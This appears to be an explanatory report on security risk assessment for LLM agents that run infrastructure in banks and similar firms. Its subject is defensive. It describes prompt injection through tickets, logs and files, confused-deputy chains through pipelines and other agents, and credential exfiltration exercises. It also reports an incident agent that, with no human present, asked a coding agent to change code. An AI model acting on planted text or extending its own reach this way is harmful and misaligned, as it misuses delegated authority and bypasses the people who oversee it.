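# Assessing the security risk of LLM agents that operate infrastructure in regulated organisations

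## What an operations agent is and what regulation adds

An operations agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to read the state of computer systems and to propose or make changes to them. An LLM is a neural network that predicts how text continues. After training on enough prose and code, it can interpret an error message or write a command. Operations is the work of keeping services running, which includes monitoring them, finding out why they fail and repairing them. Banks, hospitals, payment firms and public bodies have begun to give agents some of this work.

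Microsoft said in *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (August 2026) that its site reliability engineering (SRE) agent had handled more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 internal services, resolving "up to 50%" without a person. That figure is a maximum, so the typical share is unclear. Other firms were more divided in an August survey of 140 VentureBeat readers and panel members, reported in Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026). In that survey, 27% already let some low-risk agents deploy changes with no human check, while 35% ruled this out for the foreseeable future. The respondents selected themselves, so the split may not hold for industry at large.

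### One alert at 3:47 in the morning

Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, a page of product documentation, follows an example alert from start to finish. At 3:47 a.m., a paging service reports high memory use on an application called prod-api. "Prod" is short for production, the live systems that customers depend on. The alert starts the agent instead of waking an engineer, as it ordinarily would.

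The agent acknowledges the alert and queries the application's telemetry (the logs, metrics and traces that systems record about their own behaviour). Memory use is at 94% and has climbed for two hours. The agent finds no recent release in the deployment history, but it does find a similar incident from January, which a restart cleared. It posts this evidence and proposes a remediation (a change made to end or prevent a fault), in this case a restart. An engineer clicks "Approve". The agent restarts the application, checks that memory use has fallen to 42% and marks the incident resolved.

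The model cannot do any of this by itself, since it only takes in and returns text. Software called the harness connects it to its instructions, its tools and the environment where commands run. When the model outputs a request to run a query or command, known as a tool call, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting cycle as observing, reasoning and acting, repeated until the agent produces a final output.

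*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines an operational agent by its ability to choose its next query or action based on what it has found so far. Older monitoring software follows the same steps for every incident. An agent's adaptability makes it useful on unfamiliar faults, but it also means nobody can list in advance the exact commands it will run, so an assessor has to consider which commands it could run.

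Samaddar (2026), in *Reactive Incident Response with Azure SRE Agent*, shows the loop over more rounds by staging an outage in which a web application was cut off from its database. The agent acknowledged the alert within a second. It found that all 80 recent database calls had failed, confirmed that the network path was sound, and found in the database server's configuration that public network access was off. The diagnosis took about ten minutes. The agent then proposed several repairs, and Samaddar approved the fastest, which turned public access on and allowed traffic from any Azure service. Twenty minutes after the alert, all 65 calls were succeeding.

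The repair passed every check the agent made, but it left the database more exposed than before. Samaddar warns readers to use one of the stricter repairs in production. In a bank, someone might have closed that access on purpose. The "root cause" would then be a working security control, and reopening the access would be a security incident even though the agent's diagnosis was correct and its fix was effective.

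Restarting prod-api has a milder version of the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a payment-service release that keeps objects in a cache without limit. Memory grows, payment calls slow down, the checkout retries them, and the extra traffic slows everything further. Restarting may reduce the delay for a while, but rolling back the release removes the cause. The memory fault at 3:47 came back after an earlier restart, which fits this pattern fairly well.

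To make either repair, the agent needs privileged access, which is permission to see or change things that ordinary users cannot. New agents in Microsoft's product start with read-only permission. Once an administrator grants more, the agent can run almost any Azure command its permissions allow, though the product blocks deletions and all commands to the store of secret keys. The permitted write commands include one that assigns roles, which changes who may do what. An agent's access and its blast radius (the harm it could still do despite the enforced controls) vary with each deployment.

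### Reading, proposing and acting

Operations agents work in three modes. In read mode the agent queries systems and reports what it finds, and a person makes any change. In propose mode it prepares a specific change, and the harness holds that change until a person approves it. In act mode it makes the change without waiting for approval. Microsoft calls these settings ReadOnly, Review and Autonomous. Other schemes use numbered levels, including the one that *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) sets out for Google.

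| Mode | Who makes the change | Level in Zhao and colleagues | Level in Papapanagiotou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | A person | L1, L2 | L1 |
| Propose | The agent, after a person approves | L3 | L2 |
| Act | The agent, within limits that people set beforehand | L4 | L3, L4 |

The two schemes number their levels differently. At "level 3", a person authorises each change in one scheme but nobody does in the other, so an assessor can learn little from a vendor's level number until the vendor says which scheme it uses.

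One agent can also work in more than one mode. Google's AI Operator, which is the first to respond to production alerts, needs a person's approval for critical operations but acts alone on minor incidents. Assessors therefore have to record the mode for each kind of action.

Published research has mostly studied systems that cannot make changes. Of the 22 LLM-based systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only advised a person, six investigated with read access, and two could make changes. Neither of those two had been tested in a controlled comparison of outcomes in production. This is little public evidence compared with Microsoft's 1.5 million incidents, so an organisation that wants an agent in act mode will have to produce much of the evidence itself.

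Microsoft's *Run modes* distinguishes an agent's mode, which determines whether it asks for approval before acting, from its permissions, which determine whether it can reach a resource. If an agent in propose mode has an account that can restart every server in the company, only the approval step prevents an unwanted restart. An agent whose account can only read cannot restart anything, whatever text the model produces, unless an administrator lends it their own permissions, which Microsoft's product allows.

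Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* calls read-only assistance useful and low-risk. That seems right for damage to running systems, but it is less safe to assume for data, because an agent that only reads may still send customer records to a model outside the organisation. A regulator may care more about that than about a needless restart.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

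Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to make it act for someone other than its operator. In direct injection, the attacker addresses the agent. For example, a contractor with access to its chat window might tell it to disregard its instructions and print a configuration file. In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the agent and plants the text somewhere the agent will read it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction to approve the application in a CV, which a recruiter's LLM then scores. An operations agent reads tickets, wiki pages and logs, many of which outsiders can influence.

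Prompt injection has no clean remedy, unlike SQL injection, the older attack that David C's title compares it with. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which keep the typed text as data whatever it contains. An LLM has no equivalent separation between commands and data. It predicts the next token, a word or part of one, from all the text so far, whether the operator or a stranger wrote it. Training and filtering can make an attack less likely to work, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection.

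This is dangerous in operations because of an old problem that security engineers call the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its legitimate authority. In the prod-api example, an outsider has no right to touch the application or its database, but can file a support ticket which states that the approved fix for high memory is to open the database to outside connections. If the agent finds the ticket during its investigation and follows it, the harness sends the command under the agent's own account, and the cloud platform accepts it because that account has the permission. The outsider doesn't need to steal a password or break into a server. As Help Net Security puts it, such attacks "look like normal incident response that happens to go wrong." The survey behind that article, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), names confused-deputy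 behaviour as the main security risk in agentic operations.

David C advises planning for the worst case, in which an attacker can use the agent's tools directly. He also passes on a rule that when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied literally, this would exclude most useful operations agents, since the logs of a public website contain text from anyone who visits. A workable compromise is to let the model read widely but not make changes itself. The model drafts a change, and a separate gate that it cannot bypass checks the draft against policy, requires a person's approval if the change is dangerous, and only then applies it. Help Net Security calls this the propose-commit split.

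The ticket example also shows why a valid credential does not prove that an action was authorised. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether policy and the delegated task allow it. The agent's access token is valid whether an engineer asked for a restart or a planted ticket led to it. To tell these cases apart, the organisation needs to know who delegated the task, what the delegation covered, which system the command touched and what text led to it. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and let someone contest it afterwards. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 papers on agents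 for security work and reached much the same conclusion.

Human approval reduces the risk only partly, because the engineer who approves an action sees a summary that the agent wrote. If text planted by an attacker has shaped the agent's diagnosis, it has probably shaped the summary too.

### What a regulated organisation has to show

Any company would like to know who authorised a change, but a regulated company must also be able to show this to outsiders, long after the people involved have forgotten the details. Four duties matter most for operations agents, though the laws differ by sector and country.

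The organisation must be able to prove who changed what, so it needs an audit trail, a protected record of who did what, when and under whose authority. Microsoft lists five fields for each action its agent takes: the agent's identity, the exact operation, the time, the diagnosis that led to it, and the result. The list has no separate field for the person who approved the action, so an assessor would need to find out where that name is recorded. The record also loses its value if agents use engineers' accounts, which is why Papapanagiotou and colleagues insist that every agent have an identity distinct from any human's.

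Segregation of duties requires that the person who makes a sensitive change is not its only approver. In Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, the agent drafts a fix but cannot execute it until a manager with the Administrator role approves. Whether this satisfies the rule depends on who the manager is. Samaddar set up the agent, triggered the faults and approved the repairs, which is reasonable in a demonstration but would fail an audit at a bank.

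Approval also takes time. In Samaddar's other staged incident, an overloaded server, a harmless diagnostic command waited for approval for 32 of the 39 minutes. Delays like that push organisations towards act mode, where no one approves individual changes. Instead, one person has to propose a class of reversible actions beforehand, and another has to agree that the agent may take them.

Data locality requirements are legal or contractual limits on where an organisation may store, process or view data. Telemetry often contains more personal data than its owners expect. The web application in Samaddar's demonstration ran in a data-centre region in central India, but the preview version of the product required customers to create the agent in the eastern United States. This does not matter with test data, but a hospital would have to find out which log lines crossed the border and whether they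 contained patient data.

Finally, the organisation is responsible for its suppliers. If the company that runs the model leaks data or has an outage, the regulator still holds the bank responsible, and the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act makes this explicit for financial firms. Agents tend to add suppliers. For example, the posts collected in Microsoft's *azure sre agent* describe connections to Amazon's and Google's clouds and to Atlassian's ticketing and documentation tools. A supplier can also replace the underlying model, and the agent in use is then not exactly the one the organisation tested.

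### What a risk assessment delivers

In risk assessment, a control is a measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. Inherent risk is the risk before controls are taken into account, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place.

For the agent that looks after prod-api, one inherent risk is that planted text leads it to open the database to outsiders. Telling the agent in its prompt never to do so is a weak control, because the attack works by overriding instructions. Removing its account's permission to change network settings is a strong control, because it works whatever the model outputs. Some risk remains: the agent may restart a healthy service, or recommend the unsafe change to an engineer who makes it by hand. David C tells risk owners to expect prompt injection to remain a risk permanently, and adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a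 poor use for an LLM. An assessment must therefore be able to conclude that the agent should not be deployed.

An assessment should therefore end in a decision about a particular agent on particular systems, not just a list of risks. It should also state the conditions under which the decision holds and name the person accountable for it. For prod-api, the decision might read as follows. The agent may read telemetry once the organisation has removed customer data from it. The agent may propose restarts, but an engineer who did not configure the agent must approve each one. It may not change network settings or permissions. The approval lapses after six months, or sooner if the supplier changes the model. The head of payment operations accepts the residual risk and has the authority to switch the agent off.

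## Describing what the agent can reach and change

An agent's access varies between deployments, so an assessment starts by describing the specific deployment: who is responsible for the agent, what it reads, what it can do, where it can send data and who runs each part of it.

### Taking the inventory

The description starts with the agent's owner, the named person who accepts its risk and can switch it off. The agent also needs a stated purpose that is narrow enough to rule out some actions. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies warn that an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots. A narrower purpose, such as "Restart prod-api when it runs short of memory", leaves less room for such actions.

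The assessor then lists every input that can end up in the text the model reads: alerts, logs, tickets, wiki pages, the results of tool calls and notes the agent saved from earlier incidents. The assessor also records who can write to each one. Checking the connector that delivers the data is not enough, because an attacker may have changed the data itself. Anthropic's engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a GitHub connector that can pass its malware checks and still load a project description that an attacker has rewritten.

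The list should include each tool's operations, because a product name alone doesn't show what the agent can do. For example, a connector to a ticket system may let the agent search tickets, change them, send messages outside the company and administer the system itself. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) treats these as different risks. An update may also add a write operation to a connector that could previously only read.

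Credentials are the accounts, keys and tokens the agent can use, whether or not anyone intended it to. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work, and the employee ran it. In 24 of 25 repeat runs, Claude read the employee's cloud credentials, which were stored on the machine, and sent them to an outside address.

The inventory should list the functions available at each address the agent can reach, as well as the address itself. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could send data only to approved addresses, including the Anthropic interface it needs to work. A third party reported that a file with hidden instructions and an attacker's access key could make the agent upload a user's documents through that interface to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The address filter would allow this,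 as designed, because the interface was an approved address. Anthropic concluded that approving a destination amounts to granting every function available there.

Finally, the assessor records who runs the model, the harness and the execution environment (the machine or container where commands run). These can be three different parties. If a bank runs the harness on its own server but rents the model, the bank controls what the commands can reach and change, but the log lines the agent reads may go to the model's supplier. If the supplier also runs the harness, the bank depends on it for part of the evidence of what the agent did, and should find out beforehand what the supplier can provide. Isolation comes from the execution environment and the controls around it, and OpenAI cautions that a harness does not isolate anything by itself.

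### Four questions and three measures

Two AI developers published short methods in the summer of 2026 for turning such an inventory into a judgement. The first to appear, in July, was by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, lists the four questions that Anthropic's reviewers ask about a proposed agent:

1. What untrusted content does it take in? Untrusted input is anything the agent reads that an attacker could have written or altered.
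2. What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
3. How large is the blast radius if the agent acts against its operator's intentions? Clinton estimates this as scope times severity, so one exposed file counts for less than a whole company's files.
4. What can the organisation observe? It should be able to tell the agent's actions from a person's, and to see them in its SIEM (security information and event management system), where the security team collects and searches logs.

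OpenAI's guide, which followed in August, defines three measures. The reachable surface is the data, systems, actions and destinations available to the agent. The effective blast radius is, as before, the harm still possible despite the enforced controls. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision.

OpenAI illustrates reachable surface and blast radius with an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders. If a person must approve each message, the agent cannot disclose records that way on its own. But it has still read the records, and they may still leave by another permitted route, so the approval step limits the blast radius less than it appears to.

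The measures help compare modes. Moving the prod-api agent from propose mode to act mode does not change its reachable surface, because its account has the same permissions. But the most it can do to the running service without a further decision increases from posting a recommendation to restarting a live application.

Clinton's questions cover some things that these measures leave out, such as identity and logging. An agent that restarts servers under its own name, with full logging, gets the same result on all three measures as one that does so unrecorded under an engineer's name. OpenAI covers identity and logging elsewhere in its guide, but an assessor who used only the measures would miss them. The measures also don't show where an attack might enter, which Clinton asks about first.

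The first question overlooks mistakes that an agent makes without an attacker's involvement. Clinton advises moving quickly if the answer is "nothing", because the risk specific to agents is then near zero. This is roughly true of prompt injection, but an agent can also misread a log that contains no injected text and restart the wrong service. OpenAI's measures apply whether an attacker has manipulated the agent or the agent is mistaken. They also require the assessor to name the decision that stands between the agent and each serious outcome. It makes sense to ask the four questions first and then work out the measures for each mode under consideration.

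### Indirect reach

Both methods depend on a correct description of what the agent can do, which includes more than the permissions on its own account. Suppose a bank forbids the prod-api agent to change network settings but lets it correct faults in the deployment script. The deployment pipeline, which is software that automatically builds, tests and installs each new version of an application, follows this script.

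1. The agent's account may edit the deployment script but may not change network settings.
2. The pipeline runs whatever the script contains, under the pipeline's own account.
3. The pipeline's account may change network settings in production.
4. By adding a line to the script, the agent can open the database to outsiders.

In effect, the agent holds the pipeline's permissions. Removing the network permission from the agent's account blocked direct use, but the agent can still use the pipeline's network permission by editing what the pipeline runs. Preventing this requires an independent check, such as an engineer's review, between the edit and the run.

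Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes a chain of this kind in the software company's own systems, where the link was harder to see than a script. An agent sorted incoming bug reports on GitHub, where any user could file one. The agent could run shell commands, but its GitHub permissions only let it read the code and write to bug reports. Its workflow shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the workflow that built each night's release. Someone who took over the agent through a bug report could plant files there for the release workflow to pick up, and that workflow held the keys for publishing Cline's software. A researcher reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline acted on it only after the researcher made it public on 9 February. Cline then deleted the wrong key while replacing its credentials. Eight days later an outsider used the exposed key to publish an unauthorised version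 with harmless added code, which stayed up for about eight hours. Nothing in the agent's list of permissions would have suggested that it could lead to a software release.

An agent can also extend its reach by asking another agent. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this exposes data. In a simulated company with no attacker, a requester put a question to one agent, which passed it to a specialist agent with access to restricted records such as performance ratings. In 70 of 90 runs, restricted information reached a requester who had no right to it, and each of the ten models tested leaked at least once. The specialist had a channel for checking what the requester was allowed to see, but never used it for that.

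Ma and colleagues then changed the workflow so that each request included the requester's permissions. There were no leaks in 20 new runs, and the agents still answered the question every time. The test of this fix used a single model in the same simulation, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to a real company. Still, the result supports a cautious rule for the inventory, under which an agent that can ask another for something is recorded as also having that agent's permissions, unless a control checks who originally asked.

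Such controls are still uncommon. Surapani and colleagues call the underlying fault the transitive delegation problem, in which authority passes from one agent to the next without anyone narrowing it to the task. According to *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), no widely deployed authorisation system fully solves this problem.

To find the chains, an assessor can start by listing everything the agent can write to, including files, caches, tickets and chat channels. For each item, the assessor identifies which programs or agents act on its contents, and under which accounts. The assessor then adds those accounts' permissions to the list, along with anything new the accounts can write to, and repeats the search until nothing new appears. Where an independent check interrupts a chain, the assessor notes the check and who performs it.

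Some chains lead outside the company. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no common authority. If the prod-api agent can message a cloud supplier's support agent, the bank cannot inspect or restrict what happens on the supplier's side. The inventory should show where the bank's control ends.

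### Anthropic's incident-response agent

Clinton's article describes a case in which nobody noticed an agent's indirect reach until the agent used it. Some time before mid-2025, Anthropic built an agent to handle the routine work of security incidents. One of its three tools let it read production logs, which contained no personal information. With the other two, it could use Slack, the company's workplace chat, to open a channel for the incident and run the response there, and draft a Google document reviewing the incident afterwards.

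The reviewers approved the agent after asking the four questions about it. They found no untrusted content, because the logs and Slack messages were Anthropic's own, so an injection would take an insider or a compromised account. The agent could read widely but write only new documents and Slack messages. It could not edit, delete, change permissions or contact outside systems. The worst outcome they could construct was mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a channel that few people could open. The SIEM recorded every action, and the reviewers expected anything odd to surface there within minutes.

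In November 2025 Anthropic replaced the incident agent's underlying model, Claude Opus 4, with Claude Opus 4.5, without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the root cause in a stack trace (the list of program steps that led to an error) before any engineer had joined. Its recorded reasoning included the words "The human is not here. What if I fixed the problem?" It had no access to code, but it messaged another agent on Slack that could write code and asked for a fix. The coding agent wrote one and submitted it as a pull request (a proposed code change), which a person reviewed before it went into production.

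Clinton concludes that organisations should set limits on access and actions without relying on what today's model seems able to do, and that ordinary controls still work when an agent does something new. The case supports both conclusions, though it is a single incident reported by the company that makes the model. Human review of code stopped the agent from changing production by itself, but the reviewers' description of the agent had been incomplete. Permission to write Slack messages looked minor, but once a coding agent was reading Slack, a message could start a code change. A search for such chains would have found this route whichever model was in use. The new model was the first to take it, so organisations should also retest an agent after a model change.

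Clinton says the worst outcome after the change would be a production log line appearing in a code change. That seems too mild. If the stack trace had contained planted text, the incident agent might have passed it on, and the coding agent would have received it as a request from a fellow agent. The reviewer would then have been the only safeguard against a harmful code change that looked like a sensible repair. Anthropic's engineers warn in their post on containing Claude that a system may trust an agent's output more than raw data simply because it comes from inside the system.

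### Whether a firm's own logs are trusted

The reviewers' answer on untrusted content also needs checking, since many organisations will want to give the same one. Outsiders often supply the text in a company's logs, even though the company owns the logs and its own software writes them. When a customer types something that makes an application fail, the error message usually includes what the customer typed, and the application logs the message. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, notes that an attacker therefore needs no special access to get text to an agent that reads logs, and some of the models Shah tested ran commands planted this way. Security logs are riskier still because they record what attackers do, and *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) points out that attackers deliberately write many of the fields.

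By Clinton's definition, the logs of any service open to the public contain untrusted input. Anthropic's logs may have been an exception if they recorded nothing that users typed, but Clinton does not say so. The logs' lack of personal information does not rule out untrusted input, because a planted instruction need not contain personal information.

Internal chat can't be assumed safe either, because malicious text can end up there without a break-in or any ill intent by staff. After the February exercise, Anthropic staff posted the working malicious prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The staff then added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

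The assessment should consider each field separately, since one log can hold text that an attacker can write alongside values that they cannot. In the prod-api case, the cloud platform writes the memory reading as a number. An attacker might raise it by flooding the application with requests, but cannot put a sentence in it. The error messages beside it can contain whatever a customer typed. If an agent needs only the numbers, the organisation can withhold the rest.

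Correcting the answer probably would not have changed the decision about Anthropic's original agent, because that agent could do so little with what it read. The correction matters more now that the agent regularly works with another agent that writes code.

### The deployment record

All of this should fit on one page, which assessors can use and correct in later steps. The record below is for an imaginary bank that runs the prod-api agent in propose mode.

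| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of payment operations |
| Purpose | Diagnose memory faults in prod-api and propose restarts |
| Mode for each action | Read: telemetry, deployment history, tickets. Propose: restarts. Act: messages in the incident channel |
| Inputs, and who can write them | Memory readings: cloud platform. Error messages: any customer. Tickets: customers and contractors. Past incident notes: engineers and the agent |
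| Tools, by operation | Query telemetry; read deployment history; search tickets; post in the incident channel; request a restart |
| Credentials | The agent's own account, limited to those operations. No other keys in the execution environment |
| Destinations, and what they allow | Model supplier: receives everything the agent reads. Incident channel: 40 staff and one coding agent can read it |
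| Who runs each part | Model and harness: supplier. Execution environment: the bank |
| Indirect reach | The coding agent can propose edits to the deployment script, and the pipeline can change network settings. An engineer reviews every edit |
| Maximum completed effect | Customer data that the log filter missed reaches the supplier and the incident channel |
| Effective blast radius | That disclosure; a needless restart that an engineer approves; a harmful script edit that a reviewer misses |
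| Observability | The SIEM shows each tool call under the agent's account, with the approver's name. The supplier provides model inputs and outputs on request |
| Review again if | The model, tools, data, destinations, mode or execution environment change, or another agent joins the channel |

In this example, the most serious thing the agent can do on its own is disclose data, although the bank bought it to restart an application. An assessor who looked only at the restart permission would have put most of their effort into the approval step.

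OpenAI's checklist calls for a new review when an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new execution environment. It does not include a change of model, but the November case shows that it should. The last trigger in the table covers changes outside the deployment. For example, if the bank gives the coding agent permission to merge its own edits, the prod-api agent's reach also grows, even though nobody has changed its settings.

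An entry that nobody can fill in should read "unknown" and name the person who will find out, because a blank is easily mistaken for "none". The record also has to match what is running, including any sub-agents that agents have started without their operators seeing. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping a register of approved agents, comparing it regularly with the agents in operation, and refusing access to any agent that is not on it.

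## Building a threat model from the general risk lists

A threat model describes how a particular system could be harmed and what would prevent it. The deployment record lists what the prod-api agent can read and do. A threat model connects those entries into paths from a cause, such as a stranger's ticket, to a harmful effect, and names the control that interrupts each path. It works better to draw these paths first and then use published lists of AI risks to look for missing ones. An assessor who starts from a list tends to end up with a page of general warnings.

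### Tracing the paths

The work has four steps:

1. Draw the data flow: every person, program and data store that exchanges information with the agent, with arrows for what passes between them. Add a line wherever an arrow crosses from one party's control to another's. Security engineers call these lines trust boundaries.
2. Mark every arrow that can carry untrusted input.
3. Follow each marked arrow to every consequential action it could lead to, meaning one that changes a running service, discloses data, alters permissions or is hard to undo.
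4. Name the independent control that stops the action, and who operates it. If there is none, write "none".

A control is independent if it still works when the model's output is wrong or hostile. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes the best-known lists of software risks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends that the systems receiving an agent's requests check each one against policy, so that the model never authorises its own actions.

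At the imaginary bank that runs the prod-api agent in propose mode, one attack path starts when a customer plants an instruction in an error message. The agent reads the instruction and requests a restart, which an engineer approves. The approval is only a partly independent control, because the agent wrote the summary that the engineer reads. The bank can improve this control by making the approval screen show the exact command and a memory graph taken directly from the monitoring system.

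The same text can also reach the network settings by the longer, indirect route in the deployment record, through the coding agent and then the deployment script. The review of each script edit is a more independent control than the restart approval, because the engineer sees the code itself. The bank could also make the pipeline block any network change that the network team has not signed off.

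Some paths have no attacker. For example, a customer's account number can get past the log filter and reach the model's supplier. No control after the filter can stop this, so the entry for a second control is "none". The bank has to improve the filter, withhold error messages from the agent or accept the risk.

Recording who could start each path also gives a rough indication of its likelihood before anyone has estimated a number. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe seven kinds of attacker in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). One kind only needs to control content that the system will later read, such as a web page or a ticket. Others need a compromised supplier or an insider's access. At the bank, any customer can attempt the first two paths, but an attacker would have to compromise the maintainer of the agent's ticket connector to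 tamper with it.

### Checking the paths with STRIDE and MITRE ATLAS

STRIDE is a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The assessor considers all six threats at each part and trust boundary in the data-flow diagram.

In the incident channel, spoofing would be a message posted falsely in the prod-api agent's name. Tampering would be a change to an old incident note that the agent still consults. Repudiation means that someone can deny an action because no record proves it; for example, an engineer could deny having approved a restart. Information disclosure occurs when the account number reaches 40 members of staff. An attacker could cause denial of service by flooding the application until its memory fills, which would lead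 the agent to propose repeated restarts. Elevation of privilege occurs when the outsider gets the network settings changed through two agents and a pipeline.

STRIDE is good at finding harmful outcomes but can miss how prompt injection causes them. A ticket containing injected instructions may come from a real customer and arrive unaltered, so it would pass a check for spoofing or tampering. The privilege problem appears only later, when the agent acts on those instructions.

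MITRE ATLAS covers that mechanism. It is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, kept by MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as getting in, staying in, or taking data out. An assessor can use it to write a path as a sequence of the attacker's steps and look for a place to interrupt each one. For the longer path at the bank, an assessor using ATLAS would have reason to check whether the planted text could persist in an incident note and take effect again months later. Because the catalogue is about adversaries, it is little help in assessing a repair that goes wrong without one.

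### The two OWASP lists

OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* in August. It covers models used as components of an application. The separate *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, led by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, dates from December 2025 and covers models that act, with tools to call and a memory that lasts between sessions. It introduces its entries largely through incidents. A threat model for an operations agent needs both lists. The rows below pair their entries by number only.

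| No. | LLM applications, 2026 (2025 rank) | Agentic applications, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection (1) | Agent goal hijack: hidden text redirects the agent |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure (2) | Tool misuse: the agent uses a legitimate tool destructively |
| 3 | Excessive agency (6): more functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs | Identity and privilege abuse: credentials take the agent beyond its scope |
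| 4 | Supply chain (3) | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: poisoned tools or components that the agent loads while running |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning (4) | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption (10): uncontrolled use of computing or money | Memory and context poisoning: planted content affects later sessions |
| 7 | Misinformation (9): a credible but wrong output that someone or something acts on | Insecure inter-agent communication: forged messages between agents |
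| 8 | Hidden context exposure (7, as "system prompt leakage") | Cascading failures: a false signal spreads through automated systems |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses (8): flaws in the search layer that finds documents for the model | Human-agent trust exploitation: a persuasive explanation wins approval for a harmful action |
| 10 | Improper output handling (5): other software trusts the model's output without checking it | Rogue agents: misaligned, concealed or self-directed action |

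A model's hidden context includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tool descriptions and policy text. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover all of it, according to SC Media, which produced its account of the list in partnership with OWASP. Hidden context should therefore not contain credentials or any rule that nothing else enforces.

### Votes, incidents and the 2026 ranking

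Before the 2026 edition, OWASP ranked LLM risks by practitioners' judgement alone. For that edition, the project also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to sort them. Of these records, 6,639 had enough detail to use. Practitioners' votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project leaders told ReversingLabs, a software security firm, that they did not want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgement. The one-quarter weight was still enough to move an entry when the votes and the incident data differed widely.

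The incident ranking and the practitioner vote differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone, but practitioners voted it first. The OWASP document, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, attributes the gap to defence: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

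This is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried prompt injection or victims didn't report it. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products, so a bank whose internal agent followed instructions in a planted ticket might never appear in one. The better reason for keeping prompt injection at the top is that, as David C argued, nobody has a complete defence. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that the field now considers it unavoidable.

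Misinformation had the opposite pattern. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, which moved it from ninth to seventh overall. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls the new rank "probably still conservative". This seems right for operations agents, because their main product is a diagnosis, and a wrong one can lead to a wrong repair within minutes. An assessor of such an agent should probably treat misinformation as one of the top three risks.

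Votes and incidents both supported a high ranking for excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third. When the list began, most LLM applications were chat windows or tools that did one thing. By 2026 many had persistent memory, access to files and cloud services, and permission to carry out tasks in several steps, so a mistaken output could do more damage. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Wilson's recommended controls. They combine the policy check and human approval of the propose-commit split with read-only tools instead of general connectors, and requests made under the user's own limited identity. Constantin points out that Wilson is also chief AI officer of a security company, but the advice is conventional enough that his commercial interest does little to weaken it.

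Larry Maccherone, founder of the software firm Lumenize, disagrees with the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that a system can only repair itself if it has the agency to do so, and that adding gates and approval steps will leave organisations with agents that are less capable and less secure. He would invest in detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. He compares this to site reliability engineering, so his argument applies directly to operations agents. The argument works for restarts and rollbacks, which can be reversed if a monitor catches them quickly. It fails for customer records that have already left the bank, because detecting the leak doesn't recover them. Maccherone is also right that nobody can approve behaviour that doesn't exist yet, but a bank can still withhold a permission in advance, which restricts even behaviour nobody foresaw.

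### From entries to scenarios

An entry becomes useful once the assessor can describe what it would look like on a particular system. The scenarios below show how the entries that matter most for operations could occur at the imaginary bank. Some assume that the bank has moved the agent to act mode.

| Entry | Scenario | Independent control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection; agent goal hijack | A customer's text in an error message leads the agent to try to open the database to outsiders | The agent's account cannot change network settings |
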